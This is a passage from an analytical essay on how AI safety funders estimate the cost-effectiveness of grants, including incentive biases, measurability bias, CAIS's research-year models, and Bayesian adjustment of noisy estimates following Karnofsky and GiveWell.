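AI companies have a commercial reason to play down the danger of their products. Critics of AI have incentives too. In *why smart people make weak arguments*, May argues that writers, artists and academics whose livelihoods AI threatens are accepting weak arguments against it. If those arguments lead them to underestimate what AI can do, they will probably underestimate the chance of a catastrophe as well.

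Social pressure can also favour low estimates of impact. One reader of Zhang's post noticed a strong urge to upvote any substantive criticism of effective altruism, partly because members see self-criticism as a virtue. Another thought such criticism sometimes gets more attention than it deserves. An evaluator in that community might gain more respect by cutting an estimate than by raising it. There is no good evidence on how large these pressures are, so it would be a mistake to assume that all the bias in AI safety estimates is upward.

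### Which remedies fit which bias

Outside evaluators are the obvious remedy when organisations estimate their own impact. Zhang proposed that the community pay relatively independent people to assess its main organisations, but left Open Philanthropy off the list because nearly everyone depended on it for money. That problem remains, because an evaluator who hopes for a contract from the field's largest funder isn't fully independent of the projects that funder supports.

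Conflict-of-interest rules address only part of the problem. Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy* covers conflicts between someone's private interests and their official duties, such as a decision that could benefit a relative. A sincere belief that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe is not a private interest, so such a rule wouldn't exclude anyone for holding it. A funder that did exclude people with this belief would lose much of its expertise.

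Publishing code and inputs lets readers find mistakes, as a reader did with Rethink Priorities' figures for hens, but it doesn't help with estimates that nobody releases. To address this problem, Wolf and colleagues recommend that evaluators register their studies in advance. An AI safety funder could similarly record an estimate and a few short-term forecasts for every proposal before deciding on it, then publish them all two years later, including those for rejected proposals.

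The funder could also ask a sceptic to fill in the same five factors without seeing the original figures. If the sceptic gives the programme a 0.5% chance of success instead of 5%, the original estimate may overstate this programme's chances, and the funder should recheck it. If the sceptic agrees about the programme but puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.12%, the disagreement is about AI in general, and hiring a more independent evaluator won't resolve it.

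## Do numerical estimates favour work that is easy to measure?

Even an impartial evaluator will produce a skewed ranking if the model leaves out some of what each project achieves. Suppose a funder compares two $10 million projects, a training course and a policy campaign. The funder can count the graduates who take safety jobs and the laws that quote the campaign's proposals, but it can't measure how much the campaign changes officials' beliefs.

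| | Counted effect | Uncounted effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training course | 0.20 basis points | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Policy campaign | 0.05 basis points | 0.35 | 0.40 |

On the counted effects alone, the course costs $50 million per basis point and the campaign $200 million, so only the course meets the $100 million bar. With the uncounted effects included, the course costs $40 million and the campaign $25 million. Leaving out effects can also make the project that is harder to measure look better than it is, because some uncounted effects are harmful. If the campaign turned AI safety into a partisan issue, the funder's model would leave out that harm too.

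### Effort follows the measure

Once grantees know what a funder counts, they have a reason to do more of it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the example of paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking and instead drill the basic skills on the test.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides effort between several tasks and gets tired according to the total. In their main example, a homeowner hires a contractor and can measure whether the job finishes on time but not how careful the work is. Suppose the contractor will happily work 40 hours a week for a fixed wage, needs extra pay to work longer, and doesn't mind how the homeowner wants the hours divided. If the homeowner adds a bonus for speed, an hour spent on speed earns more than an hour spent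 on care and is no more tiring, so the contractor moves every hour to speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a job done with no care is worthless, so the best contract has no bonus, even though speed is valuable and measurable.

The result is this extreme because the contractor cares only about pay and effort. People who run AI safety projects usually care about the outcome too, so rewards for measurable work should draw them away from other work less. The model also has a more general result that is easier to apply, which is that the reward for a measured task should be weaker when the tasks competing with it are harder to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend putting the measurable tasks in one job and the rest in another. A funder could do this by paying separate teams for a training course and for exploratory research, and judging only the course by its numbers.

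### The Center for AI Safety's research years

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and field-building nonprofit, published models of programmes meant to draw researchers into AI safety. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* covers three: a prize for detecting trojans (hidden flaws that make an AI system misbehave when triggered), and a social event and a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference.

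The unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is 2,000 hours of present-day work by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on adversarial robustness, which means making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them. For each participant, the calculation is:

QARYs = role × ability × the sum over 60 years of (time on research × relevance of the topic × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI)

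A professor counts as 10 scientists, and an engineer or PhD student as a tenth of a scientist. Research on trojans has a relevance of 10, and topics the Center thinks have little to do with safety have a relevance of 0. A programme's benefit is the total QARYs with it minus the total without it. In a simplified example, a $100,000 programme gives each of 100 researchers a 1% chance of spending a 60-year career on adversarial robustness instead of an irrelevant topic. The benefit is 0.6 QARYs per researcher and 60 in total, or 600 per $1 million.

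| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan prize | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Social event | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Funding a talented scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Funding a talented PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

Taken literally, the estimate implies that a $5,200 party does more good than a year of a talented scientist's work on trojans. The party cost about $15 a head, which implies roughly 350 guests, so the estimate works out to more than 0.4 QARYs per guest, or about five months of a scientist's work. The organisers' rough headcount counted people who stayed longer than five minutes. The figure is high because many guests were professors and because the model assumes that a very slight shift in their research topics persists for years.

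Nobody measured that shift. For the prize, the modellers assumed that half the research by entrants other than engineers was already on trojans, and that 2% of all their research would move there afterwards, which raises the share from 50% to 51%. A one-off survey comparing entrants with similar researchers would need nearly 40,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting such a change, and the prize drew only about 200 participants. So the models favoured programmes with many participants rather than programmes with measurable effects, because they multiplied the number of participants by a guess about the effect on each one, which was too small to check.

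The most important guesses are about relevance. According to *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research*, switching between two plausible views of relevance could change the final impact more than 1,000-fold. Moving the prize to a topic with a relevance of 100 would make it about ten times as beneficial. The discount rate also matters a great deal. Research loses 20% of its value in the model for each year of delay, which shrinks a 60-year career to about 4.5 years' worth. This discounting was the main reason the last set of adjustments cut all three programmes' cost-effectiveness about 14-fold. The cut was nearly the same for all three, so their ranking didn't change.

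The modellers said the results should "support — not determine" decisions. They described most of the assumptions as second-hand guesses made after brief thought, and said a programme with a low score could still be worth running. The social, for instance, can't grow much, so a funder with a large budget would need other programmes too. The models were probably most useful for questions about a single programme's design. For example, the modellers estimated that cutting the workshop's prize money by $75,000 would keep about 70% of the benefit at a third of the cost.

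### From research years to reduced risk

A QARY measures the quantity of research but not how much that research lowers the chance of catastrophe. The modellers deliberately left out the effect on risk, because converting research into that effect needs strong assumptions, and evidence on who attends an event and what they work on is easier to get.

A funder with a bar of $100 million per basis point still has to convert QARYs into basis points. At the estimated rates, $100 million would buy 330,000 QARYs through workshops or 17,000 by paying scientists. If it takes 100,000 QARYs to remove one basis point, workshops cost $30 million per basis point and scientists nearly $600 million. If it takes a million QARYs, neither meets the bar. I know of no data that would settle which figure is closer, and the published models don't include a conversion rate.

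The relevance weights already contain part of the missing step, because valuing an hour of trojans research at ten hours of adversarial robustness means judging how much each reduces the risk. The unit also gives no value to work by politicians or lobbyists, so a campaign for a new law would score zero however much it helped. The companion paper, *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, similarly counts only benefits to technical safety research. It therefore leaves out anything else achieved by the Atlas Fellowship, a broader programme on rationality that came last, at 4.7 QARYs per $1 million.

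### Projects that never reach the ranking

Data requirements can also determine which projects a donor can compare. Rethink Priorities included a fund in its 2026 model only if it could get cost-effectiveness data or find enough public information to model it. It is still checking whether any climate funds qualify. It warns that a missing fund isn't necessarily worse, but a donor who gives everything through the Cross-Cause Fund gives nothing to the missing funds, as if they had scored zero.

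Rethink Priorities leaves out some options for reasons other than data. It excludes political giving because US law bars charities like it from supporting or opposing candidates, and better estimates wouldn't change that. It left out many other strong funds because staff lacked time. Its data requirement is also fairly loose, since Longview's AI fund met it with inputs that are largely guesswork.

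*Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* explains that FutureSearch needed one kind of outcome it could forecast for all 18 of its AI safety proposals. It chose whether a named outsider would take a costly, publicly documented action that relied on the project's work by the end of 2028. That ruled out community resources such as Mox and awareness-raising projects such as Doom Debates. Among the rest, full funding was forecast to make the largest difference to ControlAI, a campaign group, raising the chance that 250 parliamentarians would back its statements from 39% to 70%. Advocacy is therefore not always harder to measure than research.

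FutureSearch cautions that this order isn't a ranking of merit, because the outcomes and the amounts of money differ. ControlAI's 31-point gain would cost $1 million, while AI Safety Camp's 10-point gain would cost $50,000, so AI Safety Camp would gain over six times as much per dollar.

For Timaeus, a research group, the gain was only 3 points. Yet *Regranting in 2026* (2026), by the grantmaking platform Manifund, suggests that an early grant to Timaeus could be the best AI safety grant of 2023. Manifund based this on the money Timaeus attracted later, which it counts as a 53-fold return on $143,000. The two measures are not fully comparable, since Manifund's concerns a group's first funding and the other concerns its next donation. But later funding mostly reflects what other funders think, and they may be copying each other.

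### Funders who don't require strong evidence

In 2016, Open Philanthropy described the opposite approach, which it called "hits-based giving". It was willing to fund projects with a more than 90% chance of failure if a success would be large enough. It didn't require strong evidence, partly because work on policy and science is hard to test in advance, and partly because ideas with strong evidence usually have funders already. It also worried that staff would avoid grants that were hard to justify in public, so staff decided on a grant first and other people wrote the public explanation later.

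Open Philanthropy's main evidence for hits-based giving was a few famous successes, such as the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the crop research behind the Green Revolution. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that survivorship bias might affect such a list. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* proposed a study to count the successes, with $1,500 for whoever carried it out. A funder whose grants each have a 1% chance of becoming a hit has a 37% chance of getting no hits from its first 100, so such a count could make a good portfolio look like a bad one for years.

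The current version of Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* is somewhat stricter than the earlier one. It still doesn't require strong evidence, but says the funder tries to support only grantees with "clear goals and legible outputs". This could exclude exploratory research whose authors can't yet say what success would look like. The funder also suspects that its models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, which can be a reason to choose the safer option.

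Accounts of recent AI safety grants describe much more judgement than measurement. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, Mendel (2025) describes making decisions from his own view of the research and spending most of his time eliciting better proposals. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes staff who identify a gap in the field and recruit someone to fill it, though they also apply a minimum return on investment. According to *Our grantmaking process*, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund prefers a clear account of how a project will help but will sometimes fund work whose case is vaguer.

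Funders that move quickly also have less time to measure impact. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. The funder's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to a new organisation for alignment research, and the outcomes of both grants would be hard to count.

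### Rough numbers for unmeasured work

A defender of explicit estimates can reply that the mistake in the opening example was to enter zero for the campaign's influence on officials, and that any sensible guess would be better. The guess needn't be precise, because the campaign meets the funding bar if its influence is worth at least 0.05 basis points and beats the course if it is worth more than 0.2. Coefficient Giving admits that models can undervalue basic research and policy change, but it still estimated the value of the lead scanner, whose success depended on regulators in several countries.

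Judgement without numbers is also biased. Coefficient Giving observes that philanthropists tend to choose causes based on personal experience, geographic proximity or emotional appeal. A dramatic demonstration of an AI system deceiving its users may impress a donor more than a dull project on reporting standards, regardless of which does more good. Rethink Priorities argues that informal reasoning often has the same problems as a model and makes them harder to see. This seems especially true of omissions, since a reader can notice a missing row in a spreadsheet more easily than a consideration that a grantmaker never thought of.

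Adding rough guesses about influence can reverse the bias, however, and favour work that is hard to measure. These guesses are much noisier than counts of graduates, so if the funder takes them at face value, an overestimated campaign will often rank first, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. Ignoring every uncertain benefit, or discounting it heavily, brings back the bias towards measurable work.

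### What the funding data show

The available figures don't show AI safety grants concentrated in areas with countable results, as one would expect if funders had a strong bias toward measurable work. *A genealogy of AI safety* compares research attention with funding and finds that interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, gets about 37 times as much attention as one would expect from its grants, which total only about $1 million. Governance, whose effects are usually harder to measure than a technical result, received more funding than one would expect from its publications.

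That is weak evidence against the bias, because governance work often produces private advice instead of papers. The $1 million figure also looks too low, because Mendel's team, which funds interpretability among other subjects, expected to make over $140 million in grants in 2025.

The public records have large gaps too. Manifund (2026) notes that Coefficient Giving's database lists 75 grants so far in 2026 from its main AI fund, worth $240.6 million. The database omits three grants that together are worth about as much as those 75: the $160 million for alignment research, the $10 million for the mathematicians' institute and more than $70 million for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab. The *AI safety funder bulletin* gives totals for each funder, which don't show how measurable the funded work was.

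Even with complete records, a shortage of grants in a field may reflect a shortage of people able to judge the work, rather than a preference for work that is easy to measure. A colleague of Mendel's, who knows interpretability and theory much less well than he does, thinks the team would have made fewer grants in those areas without him. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need the rejected applications as well as the successful ones. They could ask outsiders to rate how measurable each project was without knowing which ones got money, then compare the funding rates of more and less measurable projects within fields where the funder had an expert on staff.

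## Can a prior correct an inflated estimate?

A very noisy estimate still contains some information, so a funder should adjust it rather than discard it. Bayesian adjustment combines the estimate with a prior, which is what the funder expected beforehand. The noisier the estimate, the closer the result stays to the prior. In theory this also removes the optimizer's curse, but it requires a good prior, which nobody has for AI safety projects.

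### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky made the best-known case for adjustment in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He criticised donors who multiplied rough guesses together, admitted that the result was very uncertain, and used it anyway because it was as likely to be too low as too high. Such donors give a wild guess as much weight as a careful measurement. If $1,000 would save a drowning child in front of them, but they guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives, then by their rule they should fund the research.

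Karnofsky compared this with choosing a restaurant. Most people would prefer one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars to one with 3 reviews averaging 5. BeerAdvocate, a beer review site, used a formula that in effect gave every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66. The same formula would give the first restaurant 4.70 and the second 3.97.

The choice of ten determines how strong the prior is, and Karnofsky found no formal justification for it. He believed the site had once used a higher number, and that its rankings changed dramatically when it switched to ten.

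### The formula

Charity estimates don't come with a number of reviews, so GiveWell asked Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, to work out a version that uses variances instead. Suppose the funder's prior for the true value x is a bell curve with mean m and variance τ². The estimate e equals x plus an error, which follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the probability of x given the estimate is proportional to the prior multiplied by the probability of the error:

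exp(−(x − m)² / 2τ²) × exp(−(e − x)² / 2σ²)

Adding the exponents and completing the square gives another bell curve, called the posterior:

- weight on the estimate: w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)
- posterior mean: w × e + (1 − w) × m
- posterior variance: w × σ²

The weight is the share of the variation between estimates that comes from real differences. In Karnofsky's illustrations, the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate is 10. If the error also has a standard deviation of 1, the weight is one half and the adjusted value is 5. If the error has a standard deviation of 10, the weight is 1/101 and the adjusted value is about 0.1.

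### An estimate of 1,000 times the benchmark

When an estimate is made by multiplying guesses, its errors are closer to a bell curve on a log scale, so the funder should apply the formula to logarithms. Suppose an estimate puts a project at 1,000 times some benchmark, with the same uncertainty as the invented research programme's five-factor estimate (a log variance of about 6). The funder's prior is lognormal, with its median at the benchmark and a log standard deviation of 1, which means the funder expects about two thirds of projects to be within a factor of 2.7 of the benchmark.

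1. The log of 1,000 is 6.91.
2. The weight on the estimate is 1 / (1 + 6.03), or 0.142.
3. The posterior mean of the log is 0.142 × 6.91, or 0.98, so the median is e^0.98, or about 2.7.
4. The posterior variance is 0.142 × 6.03, or 0.86. Adding half of it before taking the exponential gives the mean, e^1.41, or about 4.

The estimate of 1,000 has become about 4. Wider priors reduce it much less:

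| Log standard deviation of the prior | Weight on the estimate | Adjusted median | Adjusted mean | Mean of the prior alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 2.7 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 40% | 16 | 52 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 60% | 62 | 380 | 90 |

With the widest prior, a project picked at random already has an expected value of 90 times the benchmark, because rare, enormous successes raise the average. The estimate of 1,000 increases that expected value only about fourfold. Raising the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 3 raises the final expected value more than ninetyfold, and most of that increase is present before anyone evaluates the project.

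The result also depends on the prior's centre. The invented programme has an estimated cost of $33 million per basis point. Suppose the funder believes AI safety programmes typically cost $100 million per basis point and vary by a factor of 3. The weight on the estimate is then one sixth. The adjusted median is $83 million and the cost per expected basis point is $50 million, so the programme still meets the $100 million bar. If the funder instead believes the typical cost is $300 million, with the same spread, the adjusted median is $208 million and the cost per expected basis point is $126 million, so the programme fails. It would pass only if its original estimate were about $8 million or less.

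Further estimates can outweigh the prior if their errors are independent. If five evaluators with independent errors all estimated 1,000 times the benchmark, the narrowest prior in the table would give a median of 23 instead of 2.7. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the median would be only about 4.5. Karnofsky therefore puts much more weight on conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support.

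### Pascal's mugging

In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, a stranger claims magical powers and asks for a small sum of money, promising an enormous reward or threatening an enormous harm. However unlikely the claim, the stranger can name a reward or harm so large that paying has the higher expected value.

Karnofsky answered this with the same formula. If someone claims a value of X, and the error in the claim has a standard deviation of X, a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 adjusts the claim to X / (X² + 1). A claim of 1 becomes 0.5, a claim of 10 becomes about 0.1, and a claim of a million becomes about a millionth. Someone who instead gives the last claim a 99.99% chance of being worthless still values it at 100. Karnofsky concluded that discounts that sound very cautious can be much too small. GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* extends the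 idea to charities. If the error grows with the estimate, a higher estimate raises the adjusted value up to a point and lowers it after that.

This result depends on the prior's shape. With the table's narrow lognormal prior and a fixed error on the log scale, multiplying a claim by a million multiplies its adjusted value by about seven, so the mugger can still win by naming a big enough number. The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on Karnofsky's post, agreed that people should adjust estimates toward a prior but thought a lognormal was the wrong prior for a case like the mugging.

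In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022), Pascal's friend Arnauld suggests a different defence, which is to plan in advance for one's own mistakes about tiny probabilities. In his example, half of all muggers have a 10^−16 chance of being honest, the other half have a 10^−20 chance, and Pascal can't tell them apart. Whatever Pascal guesses, a mugger's chance of being honest averages about 5 × 10^−17, so he should halve a guess of 10^−16 and multiply a guess of 10^−20 by 5,000. If the expected reward is 1.5 times the value of his wallet by his own guess, he should therefore refuse a mugger who seems more honest and accept the offer of one who seems less honest. Pascal finds this bizarre, and Arnauld doesn't disagree.

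In a second model, the true chance is typically 10^−16, give or take two orders of magnitude, and Pascal's estimates are typically off by three orders of magnitude. Arnauld tells him to divide an estimate of 10^−12 by 225, but that doesn't follow from those assumptions. The formula gives a median nearly 600 times lower than the estimate and a mean 2.6 times higher than the estimate. Pascal maximises expected value, so he needs the mean, and in this case allowing for his errors should make him keener to pay. As with the widest prior in the table, this is because a few relatively honest muggers dominate the average, which is 4 × 10^−12 before Pascal assesses the one in front of him.

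Russell's main conclusion doesn't depend on that figure. The discount is always finite, so a large enough promise still gets through.

### Does this defeat the case for reducing existential risk?

The estimated benefits of preventing human extinction are also enormous and uncertain, so some readers took Karnofsky's argument as a reason to dismiss them. Kaas (2013), in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, argues that it isn't. (The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the new name of the Singularity Institute, funded the essay and had an obvious interest in its conclusion.)

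Kaas's main objection is that the argument only works with extreme priors. In Karnofsky's illustrations, a true value of 10 is about 10^22 times less likely than an average one. If a good estimate is that far from the prior, it makes more sense to conclude that the prior was wrong. Strong evidence can also overcome very long odds. The odds against a given person in a foreign country being a particular friend of yours may be billions to one, but if you run into that friend there, you soon have no doubt who it is.

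Kaas used Anna Salamon's 2009 estimate that a dollar of AI risk research saves about eight lives to show how sceptical a donor would have to be to prefer aid charities. Those charities were thought to save a life for about $1,000. Assuming Salamon's figure is either right or worthless, aid is the better choice only if the figure has less than roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, even ignoring future generations. This is a useful measure of the gap, but it leaves out other possibilities. The estimate could be 1,000 times too high without being worthless, and a commenter pointed out that funding the wrong people could increase the risk from AI.

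Kaas also considered a prior with a fatter tail, a power law in which 1 charity in 1,000 saves at least 1,000 lives per million dollars and 1 in a million saves at least 100,000. The second group is a thousand times rarer but a hundred times as effective, so evidence only has to favour it tenfold for both groups to contribute equally to the expected number of lives saved.

Fat tails affect the highest estimates most. The comparison below uses the same error as before. The power law has the same exponent as Kaas's and starts at the benchmark.

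| Estimate | Adjusted mean, lognormal prior (log standard deviation 1) | Adjusted mean, power-law prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 12 |
| 1,000,000 | 11 | 2,500 |

The power-law prior divides high estimates by about 400 regardless of their size, whereas the lognormal prior divides them by more as they grow. Few funders could be sure which shape is right. If a funder gives the lognormal 90% credence and the power law 10%, an estimate of a million becomes about 1,000. That is nearly a hundred times the result from the lognormal alone, partly because such a high estimate is evidence for the power law, which has the fatter tail.

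Karnofsky replied that he thought Bayesian adjustment defeats a charity that relies on the size of the stakes and makes no strong argument that it can have an impact, but that he had never thought it defeats existential risk charity in general. Yudkowsky, who coined the term "Pascal's mugging" for what he considered a fallacy, also wrote that people working on existential risk shouldn't argue from tiny probabilities of huge effects. The remaining disagreement is about how strong the arguments for particular projects are, which the formula can't determine.

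### Dickens's attempts to choose a prior

Karnofsky doesn't recommend calculating the adjustment, because he thinks a formal prior leaves out so much of what people know that intuition is often more accurate. Michael Dickens, the researcher who commented on Hazem's career estimate, had less faith in his own intuition, so he built a model.

Dickens compared charities with cash transfers to poor households. His prior was lognormal, with its median at the value of cash and a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. Applying it cut his estimate for campaigns against caging hens from 22,000 times as good as cash to 148 times. His estimate for mosquito nets, which was much more certain, fell only from 11 to 6.8. The campaigns' advantage over nets shrank from 2,000-fold to about 22-fold, and to about twofold when he halved the prior's standard deviation. Dickens called 148 and 6.8 expected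 values, but they are medians. The corresponding means are about 560 and 12, which give the campaigns a 48-fold advantage.

For AI safety, he started from a range centred on about 10^42 times the value of cash, which was so high because it counted everyone who might live in the far future. The model cut this by 36 orders of magnitude, to 342,000, yet AI safety still came out far ahead of everything else. He warned that the result depended heavily on the prior and on ranges he had guessed.

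In *On Priors*, Dickens looked for a better basis for the prior. Published estimates for health programmes ran from about $1 to $10,000 per year of healthy life and looked roughly lognormal. He decided not to use them because the sample was small, covered only health, left out programmes nobody had thought worth evaluating and contained inaccurate figures (a reader pointed out the error in the deworming estimate). Even a complete set would be misleading, because the spread of the estimates includes errors as well as real differences between programmes. A funder who used that spread as a prior would shrink new estimates too little.

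### Adjusting the total, the inputs or the decision rule

Karnofsky's formula adjusts the final figure, whereas GiveWell now mostly adjusts the inputs. For example, a trial found that treating children for worms raised their incomes as adults by 10%. GiveWell cuts this by 87%, to 1.3%, because nobody has replicated the result and it seems implausibly large given the small effects on things like years of schooling. It cuts the measured effect of vitamin A on deaths by 26%, and makes little or no adjustment to the results of trials of seasonal malaria drugs. Staff choose these discounts by judgement, without specifying a prior distribution.

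In *GiveWell's Uncertainty Problem*, the epidemiologist Noah Haber (2022) argues that GiveWell favours uncertain programmes because it compares its best guesses with a threshold and ignores how uncertain those guesses are. Haber proposes changing this decision rule. One option is to put a distribution on each input, run a Monte Carlo simulation and compare programmes by a low percentile of the result, such as the 20th. The essay shared first prize in a contest GiveWell held for criticism of its work.

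Earlier, a funder had ten grounded AI safety proposals and ten speculative ones, all with true costs typically around $100 million per basis point. Applying the 20th percentile to the best-looking proposal of each kind gives:

| | Grounded | Speculative |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost per basis point, typically | $14 million | $1.6 million |
| 20th-percentile rule | $25 million | $13 million |
| Adjusted toward the correct prior (median) | $24 million | $50 million |

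The percentile rule discounts the grounded proposal by almost exactly the right amount but discounts the speculative one much too little, so the speculative one still ranks first. The funder would have to use roughly the 11th percentile or lower to rank the proposals correctly. The rule goes wrong because its discount depends only on how uncertain an estimate is, not on how far it is from what the funder expected.

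The rule is too harsh in other cases. The invented research programme has a 98.5% chance of achieving nothing, so its 20th-percentile outcome is zero. The same is true of any project that usually fails. To avoid this, the funder would have to apply the rule to uncertainty about the programme's expected value instead of uncertainty about its outcome.

GiveWell rejected the percentile rule mainly because it would discount the same uncertainty twice, once in the inputs and again in the result. Kaas raises the same concern about Karnofsky's formula. If an analyst has already left out anything that seemed too good to be true, a funder who then shrinks the result counts the prior twice. GiveWell could remove its input discounts and shrink the final figure toward a prior for each programme, which it considers better than a fixed percentile. But it finds it easier to judge whether an effect on income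 is plausible than whether a cost-effectiveness figure is. It also worries that staff would miss mistakes if the inputs no longer had to make sense on their own.

Another reason to adjust inputs is that they differ in reliability. Suppose an estimate is 100 times what the funder expected. The funder should largely believe it if the difference comes from a count showing that a programme reached 100 times as many people as usual, but not if it comes from a guess that the research was 100 times as likely to succeed. Shrinking only the final figure treats both cases alike.

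Checking inputs one at a time can miss small errors that multiply into a large one, so when a total is surprising, GiveWell goes back to find the inputs responsible.

GiveWell doesn't always follow its own approach. It found that it had used raw data on mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide to reduce the estimated effect of nets by 59% in Chad but only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria. The resistance tests were so noisy that results within a single country often ranged from 0 to 100%. GiveWell thought this might have led it to give too little to Chad. It planned to correct the resistance figures, perhaps by using another group's modelled estimates or by moving each country's figure closer to a regional average.

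GiveWell says it doesn't know whether its discounts make its estimates more accurate, because it can't observe the true values. It doesn't expect ever to find out whether Haber's method would be better. Alex Cohen of GiveWell later confirmed that the organization still preferred to adjust inputs.

An adjustment can go wrong in individual cases. *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification*, whose author no longer endorses all of its arguments, applies a rough version of Karnofsky's formula to GiveWell's top charities. The vaccination charity New Incentives fell from second place to fourth because its estimate was more uncertain. GiveWell later reviewed an early grant to the charity and found that it had done about twice as well as forecast. A single case can't discredit the formula, which is only meant to be right on average, but a funder who used it would have moved money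 away from a charity that deserved more.

### Which projects should an AI safety estimate be compared with?

To set a prior, a funder has to decide which group of projects a new one belongs to. Karnofsky asked whether a deworming charity should start from the average deworming charity, the average health charity or the average of all charitable spending, and noted that nobody had any of those averages. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) argues more generally that the data needed for Bayesian adjustment usually don't exist. As one reply pointed out, a funder can always specify a prior anyway, but the adjusted estimate will then depend heavily on a guess.

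The choice of the prior's median could decide whether a donor prefers AI safety or global health. With about 8 billion people alive, one basis point of extinction risk is worth 800,000 lives, so the invented programme's $33 million per basis point comes to about $42 per life. GiveWell's original forecast for New Incentives was about $4,000 per life, which makes the programme look 95 times as cost-effective. Adjusting that figure with the narrow lognormal prior reduces its expected value to about 3 times if the prior's median is a charity as good as New Incentives, and to about 0.4 times if the median is a charity a tenth as good. Both medians are defensible, since New Incentives is one of the best charities GiveWell has found, and nobody knows whether a prior for AI safety projects should be centred on the best charities or on ordinary ones.

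Other AI safety projects are a more natural comparison for a funder who works only in that field. Nobody has measured how many basis points of risk any of them removed, but arithmetic still limits how cost-effective they can be. If the total risk is 10%, or 1,000 basis points, and funders spend $10 billion over a decade to reduce it, the average cost will be at least $10 million per basis point, even if they eliminate the risk completely. If no project does harm, at most a tenth of that money can go to projects that cost $1 million per basis point or less. Salamon's figures put the cost at under $90,000 per basis point, a rate at which $90 million could remove the whole risk. A funder has good reason to doubt such an estimate, even without knowing the exact shape of the prior.

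Priors for individual inputs are easier to find. Suppose the funder looks up 100 earlier research programmes and finds that AI companies adopted the results of two. If programmes vary by a factor of 3 and the original guess of a 5% chance of success is uncertain by the same factor, the adjusted figure is halfway between 2% and 5% on a log scale, or about 3.2%. That raises the invented programme's cost from $33 million to $53 million per basis point, which is still below the bar. The funder can't do the same for the share of the risk that a success would remove, because there are no past AI catastrophes to calculate it from.

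## What if the model is wrong, or no single probability is justified?

Bayesian adjustment requires a figure for how noisy an estimate is, and funders usually calculate it from their uncertainty about the inputs. But the formula that connects the inputs may also be wrong. Some philosophers go further and argue that the evidence doesn't support any single probability for questions like the long-run effect of AI safety work.

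### The chance that the argument is flawed

When analysts calculate the probability of a catastrophe, their figure is right only if their argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to allow for the chance that it isn't. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, analysts put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, so the reader's total is about a thousand times the analysts' figure.

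A flaw in a model can mean that the true risk is lower as well as higher, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. An unlikely flaw would also barely change a probability of 10%, such as the invented research programme's figure for the chance of an AI catastrophe. But the programme's effect on that chance is tiny, so the estimate of that effect is much more sensitive to mistakes in the model.

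Suppose a model shows that a project lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in a million, and there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong:

| Average effect if the model is wrong | Expected reduction in risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.99 in a million |
| Lowers the risk by 1 in 1,000 | 11 in a million |
| Raises the risk by 1 in 10,000 | About zero |
| Raises the risk by 1 in 1,000 | −9 in a million |

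The answer depends almost entirely on what happens in the 1%. A project can also do harm, so allowing for mistakes could raise or lower the estimate. An effect of 1 in 1,000 in either direction is hard to imagine for a small workshop, so the funder can probably ignore the problem. Such an effect is much easier to imagine for research that AI companies might use to build more powerful systems.

A 1% chance of error is probably too low for most impact estimates. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Another study found flaws in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, and audits have found errors in most spreadsheets used at work. Many of these errors are small, though the deworming spreadsheet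 contained larger ones.

If there is a 10% chance that the invented programme's model is wrong, the programme's expected benefit still meets the $100 million bar unless it raises the risk by more than 1.7 basis points on average when the model is wrong.

### Why simulated ranges can be too narrow

A Monte Carlo simulation uses the same formula in every run. The invented programme's 90% range of 0.005 to 17 basis points is very wide, but it leaves out the possibility that the programme does harm, because a product of probabilities can't be negative.

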